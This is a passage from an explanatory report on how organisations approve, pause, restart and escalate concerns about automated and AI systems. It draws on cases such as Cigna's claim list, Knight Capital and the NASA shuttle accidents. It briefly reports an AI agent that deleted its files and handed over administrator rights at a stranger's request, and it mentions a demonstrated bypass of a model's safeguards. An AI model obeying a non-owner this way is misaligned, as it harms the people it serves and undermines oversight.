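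Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the practice as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and said manual review would require many more doctors.

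Muney's defence suggests that Cigna made the real decisions when it drew up the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to it. Staff estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they warned of "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Someone had weighed the consequences and could have rejected the change, while the doctors' signatures on individual denials added very little.

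However, a list cannot reflect a patient's circumstances. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, so it would probably never have learned of most such mistakes.

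No court has yet decided whether the doctors' sign-offs counted as proper reviews. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) mentions the 1.2 seconds only as an allegation. The court found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, so those three could not sue over its use. It also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, the plaintiffs had not identified the specific plan terms that entitled them to payment.

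The other three plaintiffs could continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports Cigna's argument that the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

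By 24 August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to file arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

### Approving an action, a class of actions or a limit

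Approving each action separately works best when actions are few, serious and hard to reverse. As the number grows, people may develop approval fatigue and stop reading the requests because most are harmless. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before it changes files or runs most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which the company published a month earlier, found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%.

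These figures are consistent with approval fatigue but do not prove it. Careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. And experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

Approving a class of actions means approving the rule that governs them. The approver can spend days on one rule, ask for tests and consult specialists, which makes all four conditions much easier to meet. But the rule may not fit an unusual case like van Terheyden's, or circumstances may change after approval. The retailer's refund rule became dangerous two days after the controller approved it, when a carrier changed its codes. An approval that expires, or that lapses when the data change, reduces this risk.

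Limits set in advance are useful because they restrict what a system can do without anyone having to predict how it will go wrong. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections had reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The limits reduced the damage the agent could do, so fewer of its actions needed approval.

However, a limit on each action does not limit the total. The retailer's agent made 600 wrong refunds averaging €50, all within the €100 limit. A cap on total daily refunds could have stopped the losses earlier. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising AI agents. They also argue for checking an agent's authority every time it uses a tool, instead of trusting it broadly from the start. Software can do this by comparing each action with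 a policy that a person has approved, and can refer exceptions to a human reviewer. Some companies also use AI systems as approvers.

Aghion and Tirole describe another option, where the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior reviews the result, reversing it only if the loss exceeds the cost of reversal. This suits a refund that the retailer can reclaim, but is little use after an agent has deleted the only copy of a database. They also distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberately leaving minor matters to a subordinate. The reviewer with 2,000 daily proposals could delegate in this way by approving a rule for the 1,900 routine cases and examining the 100 with the most at stake. The system would still decide the routine cases, but the records would show this, and the reviewer could honestly answer for the rule.

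### Effective challenge in US banks

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis of a model's risks by objective experts who bring about appropriate changes, from development through to monitoring in use. The guidance covers bank models that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, such as the likelihood that a borrower will default. The experts must know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing and influence in the organisation to get it changed.

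Expertise corresponds to competence, and an approver needs standing for a refusal to take effect. Independence matters for the reason Fama and Jensen give, since an expert whose bonus depends on launching a model has an interest in approving it. The guidance does not list time as a separate requirement, although critical analysis takes time. According to the guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, a bank can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is complete.

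The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued SR 26-2, their guidance on managing models, on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7 from 2011. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

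SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It leaves banks to work out suitable controls for these systems. It excludes simple rule-based software too, so it would probably not cover the retailer's refund agent or a matching list like Cigna's, even if a bank ran them.

### How to test an approver

A manager who wants to know whether a reviewer is really deciding might begin by counting refusals. The number means little unless the manager also knows how many proposals were faulty, as two imaginary reviewers illustrate:

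| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty proposals | 20 | 400 |
| Faulty proposals refused | 20 | 20 |
| Sound proposals refused | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal rate | 1% | 1% |
| Faulty proposals approved | 0 | 380 |

Aghion and Tirole point out another problem with counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. Subordinates do not propose projects they expect a superior to reject, so a strict superior may have little left to refuse. The same can happen with software if its developers adjust it after each refusal.

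A planted-error test avoids this problem because the tester knows the right answer in advance. The tester writes faulty proposals that look like ordinary ones, mixes them into the reviewer's normal work and counts how many the reviewer refuses. A safeguard must stop any faulty proposal the reviewer approves from taking effect. The tester should also include proposals known to be sound, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error.

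Suppose the tester plants 40 errors among the 2,000 daily proposals. A reviewer who examines 100 proposals at random and signs the rest will catch about two. A reviewer who catches 30 has a detection rate of 75%, although with only 40 errors the true rate could plausibly be between 60% and 86%. At Cigna, a tester could have planted claims that did not match the list but that the patient's file clearly justified. A doctor who never opened the file could not have recognised them.

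Airports use a similar method to test security staff. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. In the laboratory study *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test with many planted errors may therefore make a reviewer seem more vigilant than usual. Planting a few over several months gives a more realistic result, but the test still covers only the kinds of error the tester thought of.

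Computer logs are easier to collect as evidence, and they can show whether a reviewer opened the relevant file and for how long. An average of 1.2 seconds per file is strong evidence that the reviewer did not think carefully, though a long reading time does not prove that they did.

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) proposes a score for how far an organisation's documented authority differs from the authority people exercise in practice. Investigators would compare the official approver of past decisions with whoever appears from emails and other records to have made them. They would also analyse who communicates with whom and interview staff about whom they consult. In Shariff's invented example, a newly promoted director has the formal right to approve large discounts, but sales staff still take their requests to the previous director. Shariff has not tested the method,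 though a pilot is planned.

Comparing names would not have exposed the problem at Cigna, because the doctors who had to approve were the ones who signed. Investigators would have had to consider whether the software, or the people who wrote its list, had made the decisions. Shariff's proposal partly allows for this through a separate check on who sets an AI agent's goals and limits, and who controls the data it uses to establish its own authority.

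## Who may stop a running system, and why do stops so often not happen?

An approver who doubts a proposal can wait, and nothing happens in the meantime. Once a system is running, more of the doubtful actions go through with each hour of waiting. Stopping a system is therefore more urgent than refusing approval, and it is usually easier to reverse. If a duty officer pauses a refund agent at midnight and finds nothing wrong, the agent can run again at one o'clock, and some customers get their money an hour late.

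The best person to stop a system is often someone junior, because the person on duty may see it misbehave hours before a senior manager hears about it, and can pause it without understanding the cause. That person needs only a good reason to think something is wrong, and doesn't have to judge how a rule will work across thousands of cases, as someone approving it would.

### What a pause is worth

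Suppose a retailer much larger than the one in the earlier example has an agent that pays out £20,000 in refunds an hour. At two in the morning the duty officer notices an odd pattern and judges there is a 10% chance that all the refunds are wrong. Pausing the agent costs £1,000 an hour, because clerks must handle genuine claims by hand and some customers will complain.

If the agent keeps running, the expected loss is 10% of £20,000, or £2,000 an hour. The pause costs half as much, so the officer should pause the agent even though it is probably working properly. More generally, pausing is worthwhile when

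p × L > C

where p is the probability of a fault, L is the hourly loss if the fault is real, and C is the hourly cost of the pause. In this case the two sides are equal when p is 5%. The officer's 10% is only a guess, but it doesn't have to be accurate as long as the true figure is above 5%.

Now suppose the officer needs the finance controller's permission, and the controller is asleep and takes three hours to answer. If the fault is real, the agent pays out £60,000 in wrong refunds during the wait, whereas a three-hour pause would have cost £3,000.

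If the retailer usually recovers more than half of any wrong refunds, the expected loss falls below £1,000 an hour, and letting the agent run while someone checks is cheaper than pausing it. The case for pausing is much stronger when the harm is an injury or a deleted database.

The calculation also shows why a sensible officer may stop pausing the system. Over ten such nights, nine of the alarms will be false on average. Ten one-hour pauses cost £10,000 and prevent £20,000 in wrong refunds, so pausing every time saves £10,000 overall. But a manager who judges each pause by its result will see nine mistakes and one success. If the manager complains about the nine, the officer will learn to wait until the fault is certain. It would be fairer to judge each pause by what the officer knew at two in the morning.

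### Perez's four questions

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez asks four questions about any means of stopping a system: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The last question is whether a stop requires expert judgement or just a bystander's word. Perez compares the different answers adopted for escalators, chemical plants and railways. The last column of this table applies the same questions to the retailer's agent.

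| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can someone stop? | The whole machine, at once | The process, but only in a set order | A train, with effects on the trains behind it | New refunds, but not payments already sent |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Drivers and controllers; passengers can raise an alarm | The duty officer |
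| On what evidence? | A danger that anyone can see | Instrument readings beyond limits set in advance | Signals and events listed in rule books | Refunds far above the usual rate |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | That of trained staff and officials | Both passengers' and staff's | The duty officer's, even without a diagnosis |

Any rider may stop an escalator in an emergency, but people sometimes fail to do so. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and a couple of them pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked stop button, although it worked and they could see the danger. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten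 days later. Afterwards the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to press the button. In July the same escalator trapped another rider, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. One quick response does not prove that the campaign worked, but such reminders cost little.

At a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, and cutting the power may release them. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, and automatic systems do the same when a reading crosses a limit. Following this order makes the shutdown safer, but staff still have to interpret the readings correctly. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators blamed a familiar problem, condensed water in the pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan,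 a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers.

Railways have a different difficulty, because a train that stops suddenly may block the one behind it. On modern trains the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get out safely. In 2013 an electrical fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it. A clerk who reports a faulty refund rule and hears nothing back is in a similar position, with less at stake.

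Older railway rules had a good default for when no signal came. Before radio, crews clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next train. A driver who set one off had to stop, then go forward cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The same default would suit a paused refund agent, which would stay off if nobody replied to the duty officer.

### The California refinery rule

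The person who sees a danger is often not qualified to shut the process down. US federal law assigns emergency shutdowns at chemical plants to qualified operators, while other employees may only refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California added a measure between these two. Its rule for petroleum refineries, which took effect in October 2017, requires employers to have "Stop Work procedures".

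Under the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down partly or completely because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

This arrangement lets anyone raise the alarm but leaves the shutdown to someone who knows how to do it safely. The operator has intervention authority because the clause does not require a manager's consent. Other employees can only recommend a shutdown, which is weaker than escalation authority as defined earlier because the clause sets no deadline for the operator to answer. Employers must reply to written hazard reports within 30 days, which is too slow when a pipe is leaking.

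Employers must also document the recommendations and the shutdowns. Comparing the two records would show how often operators decline to act, and whether they had a warning before an accident. A retailer could do the same by logging every request to pause the agent, including those the duty officer turns down.

The rule may change. In a notice also titled *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board proposed amending several parts of the rule, including the part on employee participation, which contains the stop-work procedures.

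### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied how often people stop AI systems, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The study coded 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

In the other 241 incidents something did stop the system, but only 32 of these stops were technical cut-offs that worked in real time. The rest were decisions by institutions, such as a company withdrawing its product, a regulator suspending a permit, a court issuing an order or a cloud provider cutting off access.

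For each of the 972 incidents without a stop, the study asked whether one had been feasible:

| | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but something necessary was missing | 632 |
| — of which the missing element was authority | 506 |
| — of which the missing element was technology | 126 |
| No stop was possible even in principle | 0 |

Whether authority or technology is missing depends heavily on the kind of system. Among the most autonomous systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. These figures are only weak evidence that a firm with an AI agent should worry more about building a working control than about who may use it, because Perez's category includes any autonomous machine. Of the 30 cases without the technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved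 robots and only 6 involved software agents. A self-driving car that cannot recognise a hazard in time needs better sensors, whereas a refund agent needs someone to revoke its access to the payment system, which is easier to arrange in advance.

"Authority" is also broader in this study than in a company's internal rules, because it includes the powers of courts and regulators and legal duties to remove harmful material. Perez counts most deepfakes as cases of missing authority because no law required anyone to take them down or offered a remedy across borders. In another example, US courts used the COMPAS software for years to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no court or other body halted it. The 506 cases therefore don't measure how often employees wanted to stop a system but lacked permission. For an organisation deciding who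 may pause its own software, the 340 unused stops may be more relevant, although these also include legal powers that nobody invoked.

The coding is uncertain too. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. They agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. The agreement score for feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez resolved the disagreements under set procedures and personally decided those involving autonomous systems or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. There is no agreement figure for the split between authority and technology.

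Even the definition of a stop is hard to apply. It excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, but the study counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the Tempe crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The suspension may have protected other pedestrians.

Finally, the database contains only reported incidents. If a duty officer pauses an agent after two minutes and nobody loses money, probably nobody will report it. The true share of failing systems that someone stops could therefore be well above 20%. The data are better evidence of what was missing when things went badly wrong than of how often people stop failing systems.

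### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a faulty system kept trading while its staff looked for the cause. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July its technicians installed new code on the program's eight servers, but one of them missed a server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on. The old code no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges.

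From about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", Power Peg being the name of the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9:30.

Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

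Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no supervisory procedures to guide staff in a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

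Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so disconnecting first and investigating afterwards would almost certainly have been cheaper. The staff involved may not have known whether they were allowed to disconnect one of the firm's main trading systems, or how serious a problem had to be before they should. The SEC concluded that Knight should have told its technology staff clearly when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A written trigger, such as any account exceeding its limit by a set amount, would have given them permission in advance. The limit could also have stopped the orders automatically, faster than any person could.

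Knight accepted the SEC's jurisdiction but neither admitted nor denied its findings. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Pilots who land anyway

Clear guidance does not guarantee that anyone will stop. Many firms give workers stop-work authority, the right to halt a task they consider unsafe, but there seems to be little research on how often workers use it. There is better evidence on a similar decision in aviation, the go-around. Airlines tell pilots to break off a landing, climb and try again if the aircraft is not stable by a certain height, for instance because it is too fast or too high.

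*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in about 3% of those. In 10,000 approaches, roughly 400 would be unstable and about 12 of those crews would go around. The pilots have the controls, the training, the authority and an explicit instruction to go around, so none of Perez's four questions fully explains why the other crews land.

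The project surveyed 2,340 pilots worldwide about their most recent unstable approach or go-around. Pilots who had experienced both were randomly assigned one to recall, which made the comparison fairer. Even so, people may remember a decision differently once they know how it turned out. Blajev and Curtis found that the industry as a whole had come to accept landing from an unstable approach. Pilots were not very aware of the risks and thought the official criteria were unrealistic. Crew members also communicated poorly about the decision. Each unstable approach that ends in an ordinary landing probably strengthens a pilot's belief that the rule is too strict.

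Managers did little to change this, and the project found them generally disengaged from the problem. Only 164 of 880 visits to the managers' survey led to a completed response, which Blajev and Curtis interpret as further evidence of disengagement. It might equally show that managers are busy, and the researchers acknowledge that those who answered may not be typical.

The pilots are also partly right about the criteria. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits, and the manoeuvre carries a higher risk of losing control than other phases of flight. Going around makes sense only when landing would be more dangerous, and some approaches that count as unstable may carry very little risk. But just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had made a fully stable approach, so a rule based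 only on the approach misses many dangerous landings. Blajev and Curtis recommend revising the criteria and making clear that pilots can still go around later in the landing.

Blajev and Curtis also recommend that airlines follow up every unstable approach that ends in a landing, without punishing the crew. Crews would then have to explain why they carried on, whereas most organisations ask people to explain why they stopped. This removes part of the incentive to do nothing. At the retailer, a manager could review each night on which refunds passed the agreed trigger and the duty officer left the agent running. Blajev and Curtis think automated warnings could be the most effective single measure, because a warning reduces the pilot's need to judge the situation alone under pressure.

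### The cost of stopping wrongly

Giving everyone the power to stop a system carries its own risk, because unnecessary stops also do harm. An emergency stop on an escalator can throw riders off balance, so Washington's transit authority, fearing pranksters, once avoided publicising its stop buttons. It changed this policy only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled her. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

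Railways punish people who misuse emergency systems but protect those who make honest mistakes. On London's railways it is an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". A passenger who smells smoke has reasonable cause, even if there turns out to be no fire. An organisation that wants its duty officers to act could adopt the same test.

A stop can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order because it assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government then issued a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.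 Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

More precise controls make a stop less disruptive. If the duty officer can pause refunds for one carrier, or lower the limit from €100 to €20, a false alarm affects fewer customers and the officer has less reason to hesitate. But the officer needs some idea of the cause to choose the right partial stop. Knight's staff had misunderstood the fault when they removed the new code. Switching off the whole router would have been safer.

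Anyone with a powerful stop control must be able to prove who they are. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights at the request of a stranger, who had only changed their display name to match the owner's.

### Why restarting needs a separate approval

A system can still cause harm after it is stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and applied too few hand brakes. The train therefore also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Pausing software can also leave actions under way, such as payments already scheduled or instructions already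 sent to another system. Someone has to check these even if the system never restarts.

Restarting a system requires a different kind of evidence from pausing it. The duty officer whose agent would lose £20,000 an hour if faulty was right to pause it on a 10% suspicion. Restarting makes financial sense only once the chance of a fault is below 5%, and waiting alone does not lower that chance. Somebody has to examine the refunds, find the fault or rule it out, and test any repair. If that work reduces the chance of a fault to 1%, the expected loss from running the agent is £200 an hour, which is less than the £1,000 an hour it costs to keep it off.

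Delay is also more expensive before a stop than before a restart. If the fault is real, waiting for permission to stop costs £20,000 an hour, while waiting for permission to restart costs £1,000. A requirement to consult the finance controller therefore does much less damage at the restart. But a controller who was away for three days would still cost the firm £72,000, so the controller needs a deputy with the same power. Separating the two decisions also makes stopping easier, because an officer who had to certify that the agent was safe before restarting it might prefer not to stop it.

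Aviation regulators ground aircraft until the danger has been dealt with. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 787 until airlines modified the battery system. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of a second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted that order in November 2020 and required corrective action on every aircraft before it flew again. Neither order set a return date or required the accident investigation to finish first.

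The California refinery rule requires employers to carry out a safety review after a partial or unplanned shutdown, before hazardous materials go back into the process. The review has to confirm that repairs meet the design specifications, that the equipment works, that proper procedures are in place, and that staff have been trained on any changes. Employees with experience of the process must take part, including an operator who currently works in the unit. That operator may know about a recurring fault that isn't in the design documents.

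AI laws and company policies rarely describe such conditions, but Anthropic's two models returned in a similar way. The US government had justified its order by citing a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, but still trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block it. Access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July 2026.

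## Who may take a concern past the person in charge?

A junior employee who sees a system going wrong may have no power to pause it, and sometimes the fault is in a rule that a pause would not correct. In either case, the employee needs someone else they can ask to act. If the imaginary retailer's clerk had told only the team leader about the wrong refunds, the clerk would have reported the problem but not escalated it.

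### How escalation differs from reporting

An escalated question requires an answer, unlike a report. This requirement has little effect unless the organisation decides who must answer, how soon, and whether the disputed action continues in the meantime.

Whoever receives the concern has to be someone other than the person who made the original decision. By approving the refund rule, the finance controller had already judged it sound, and Lerner and Tetlock found that people who have committed themselves to a decision tend to defend it. The receiver also needs the power to change the decision or send it back.

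The deadline for a reply should depend on how fast the harm can happen. The retailer's chief risk officer had two working days to reply, so a clerk who wrote on a Friday could wait until Tuesday while the software kept paying refunds all weekend. A deadline in hours makes more sense for an automated system. The right in the California refinery rule has no deadline, which makes it weaker still.

The retailer had no rule for refunds in dispute, so the refunds continued. That may be reasonable if the firm can recover the money, perhaps with a reduced limit until someone answers the concern. If an agent is about to delete records, the deletion should wait. Without a rule, the person whose decision is in dispute can get their way by delaying, because the action will be over before anyone answers.

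### Challenger and Columbia

Two space shuttle accidents show what can happen when staff have no independent way to raise a concern with more senior people. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching because cold could stop rubber seals in the boosters from working. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice on a conference call. Thiokol's managers then talked in private, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

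The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also said that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves and try to solve them.

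On 16 January 2003, insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers turned the requests down, partly because they had not come through the official channel. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The engineers could hardly prove it was unsafe without the pictures. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

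### NASA's technical authority and dissent path

The Columbia board recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. It would own the technical requirements and decide on every request to depart from them. NASA now has three such authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Their staff work alongside a programme's managers but report through a separate chain to officials at headquarters, and NASA funds their positions separately. A programme manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs the relevant authority's agreement. The technical authorities therefore have some authority to decide, and they also give engineers someone outside the programme to approach.

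NASA's management rules also give individuals a formal way to dissent. A person who disagrees with a decision may accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or raise a "dissenting opinion". If they raise one, and time permits, the two sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The statement goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told about it. The managers who decide must record their answer and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

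The rules call for a timely decision but set no fixed deadline. A dispute between a manager and a technical authority should preferably be settled before the action starts, but the manager may inform the next level up and then proceed "at risk" while the dispute continues. This is workable for a design choice that engineers can undo, but it gives little protection if the action is a launch.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and approved the launch. Neither official appealed, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July, though this does not prove that Griffin was right. The objections did reach the person who decided, which had not happened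 before the Challenger launch in 1986.

People may avoid a formal process for raising a concern simply because it is tiring to use. In July 2013 the astronaut Luca Parmitano nearly drowned during a spacewalk when water leaked into his helmet. Water had appeared in the same helmet a week earlier, and the team had blamed a drink bag. NASA's investigators found that staff were reluctant to start a formal anomaly investigation because they thought the process took too much work.

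In February 2026 NASA published its investigation of the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose thruster problems kept two astronauts on the space station for about nine months. According to Wattles at CNN, the report described weaknesses in "NASA's oversight model" and in the wider culture of commercial human spaceflight. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that administrator Jared Isaacman blamed failures of decision-making and leadership as well as technical flaws, and warned that they could erode the agency's safety culture. NASA did choose caution at the end of the flight and brought the capsule home empty, although Boeing was confident that it could carry the crew. The dissent path was available throughout the programme but did not prevent the failures Isaacman described. His general criticism of leadership does not show whether engineers used the path and were overruled,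 or thought it pointless to try.

### Martha's Rule in English hospitals

Hospitals in England let patients and their families, as well as staff, take a concern past the person in charge. Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after a fall from her bicycle injured her pancreas. Her family had warned staff that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

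Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* explains that anyone who has spoken to the care team and still thinks a patient is deteriorating can call a dedicated number for a rapid review by a different team. The reviewers are usually critical care nurses or doctors who work across the hospital. They did not choose the patient's treatment, so they have less reason to defend it. NHS contracts require hospital trusts to have the rule in place by 31 March 2027, but NHS England's core standards let each hospital choose its own processes and roles.

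People made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The latest full breakdown, from NHS England, runs to May 2026:

| Calls, September 2024 to May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All calls | 16,160 |
| Calls about acute deterioration | 4,986 |
| — of which led to a change in treatment | 2,965 |
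| — — including a transfer, for example to intensive care | 664 |

About 18% of all calls therefore led to a change in treatment for a deteriorating patient. Of the other calls, more than 4,200 exposed clinical problems such as late medication or tests, and a similar number helped sort out communication or discharge plans.

These counts cannot prove that the rule saves lives. Nobody knows how many patients would have received the same treatment an hour later without a call. Nor does a change in treatment always save a life, and the changes reported in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) include 57 cases in which a patient moved to end-of-life care. One patient may account for several calls. The monthly total has grown partly because more hospitals joined, so it does not show whether ward staff have become better or worse at listening.

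Staff made 1,937 calls up to March 2026, and 60% concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29% of calls from families. This suggests that trained people saw real danger and still could not get a response on the ward. The number of staff calls is especially hard to interpret, because a fall could mean either that ward teams had started to listen or that staff had given up calling. Someone quoted by South West Londoner thinks fewer calls might eventually be a better sign, if staff can raise concerns safely without the rule.

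Call records also exclude people who never called. A survey in September 2025 found that 32% of the public had heard of the rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know of it, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). An evaluation at three hospitals found barriers for groups including isolated patients, older adults and people with language difficulties. It also found that hospitals needed to tell callers more clearly what they had done in response. A larger study, NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation*, will spend three years comparing how hospitals apply the rule and examining deaths and intensive care admissions.

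### Automatic escalation and too many alarms

Software can escalate a concern whenever a measurement crosses a threshold, without anyone having to notice the problem and decide to speak up. Hospitals do this with early warning scores, which combine readings such as heart rate and temperature. Staff should call for help when the score is high enough.

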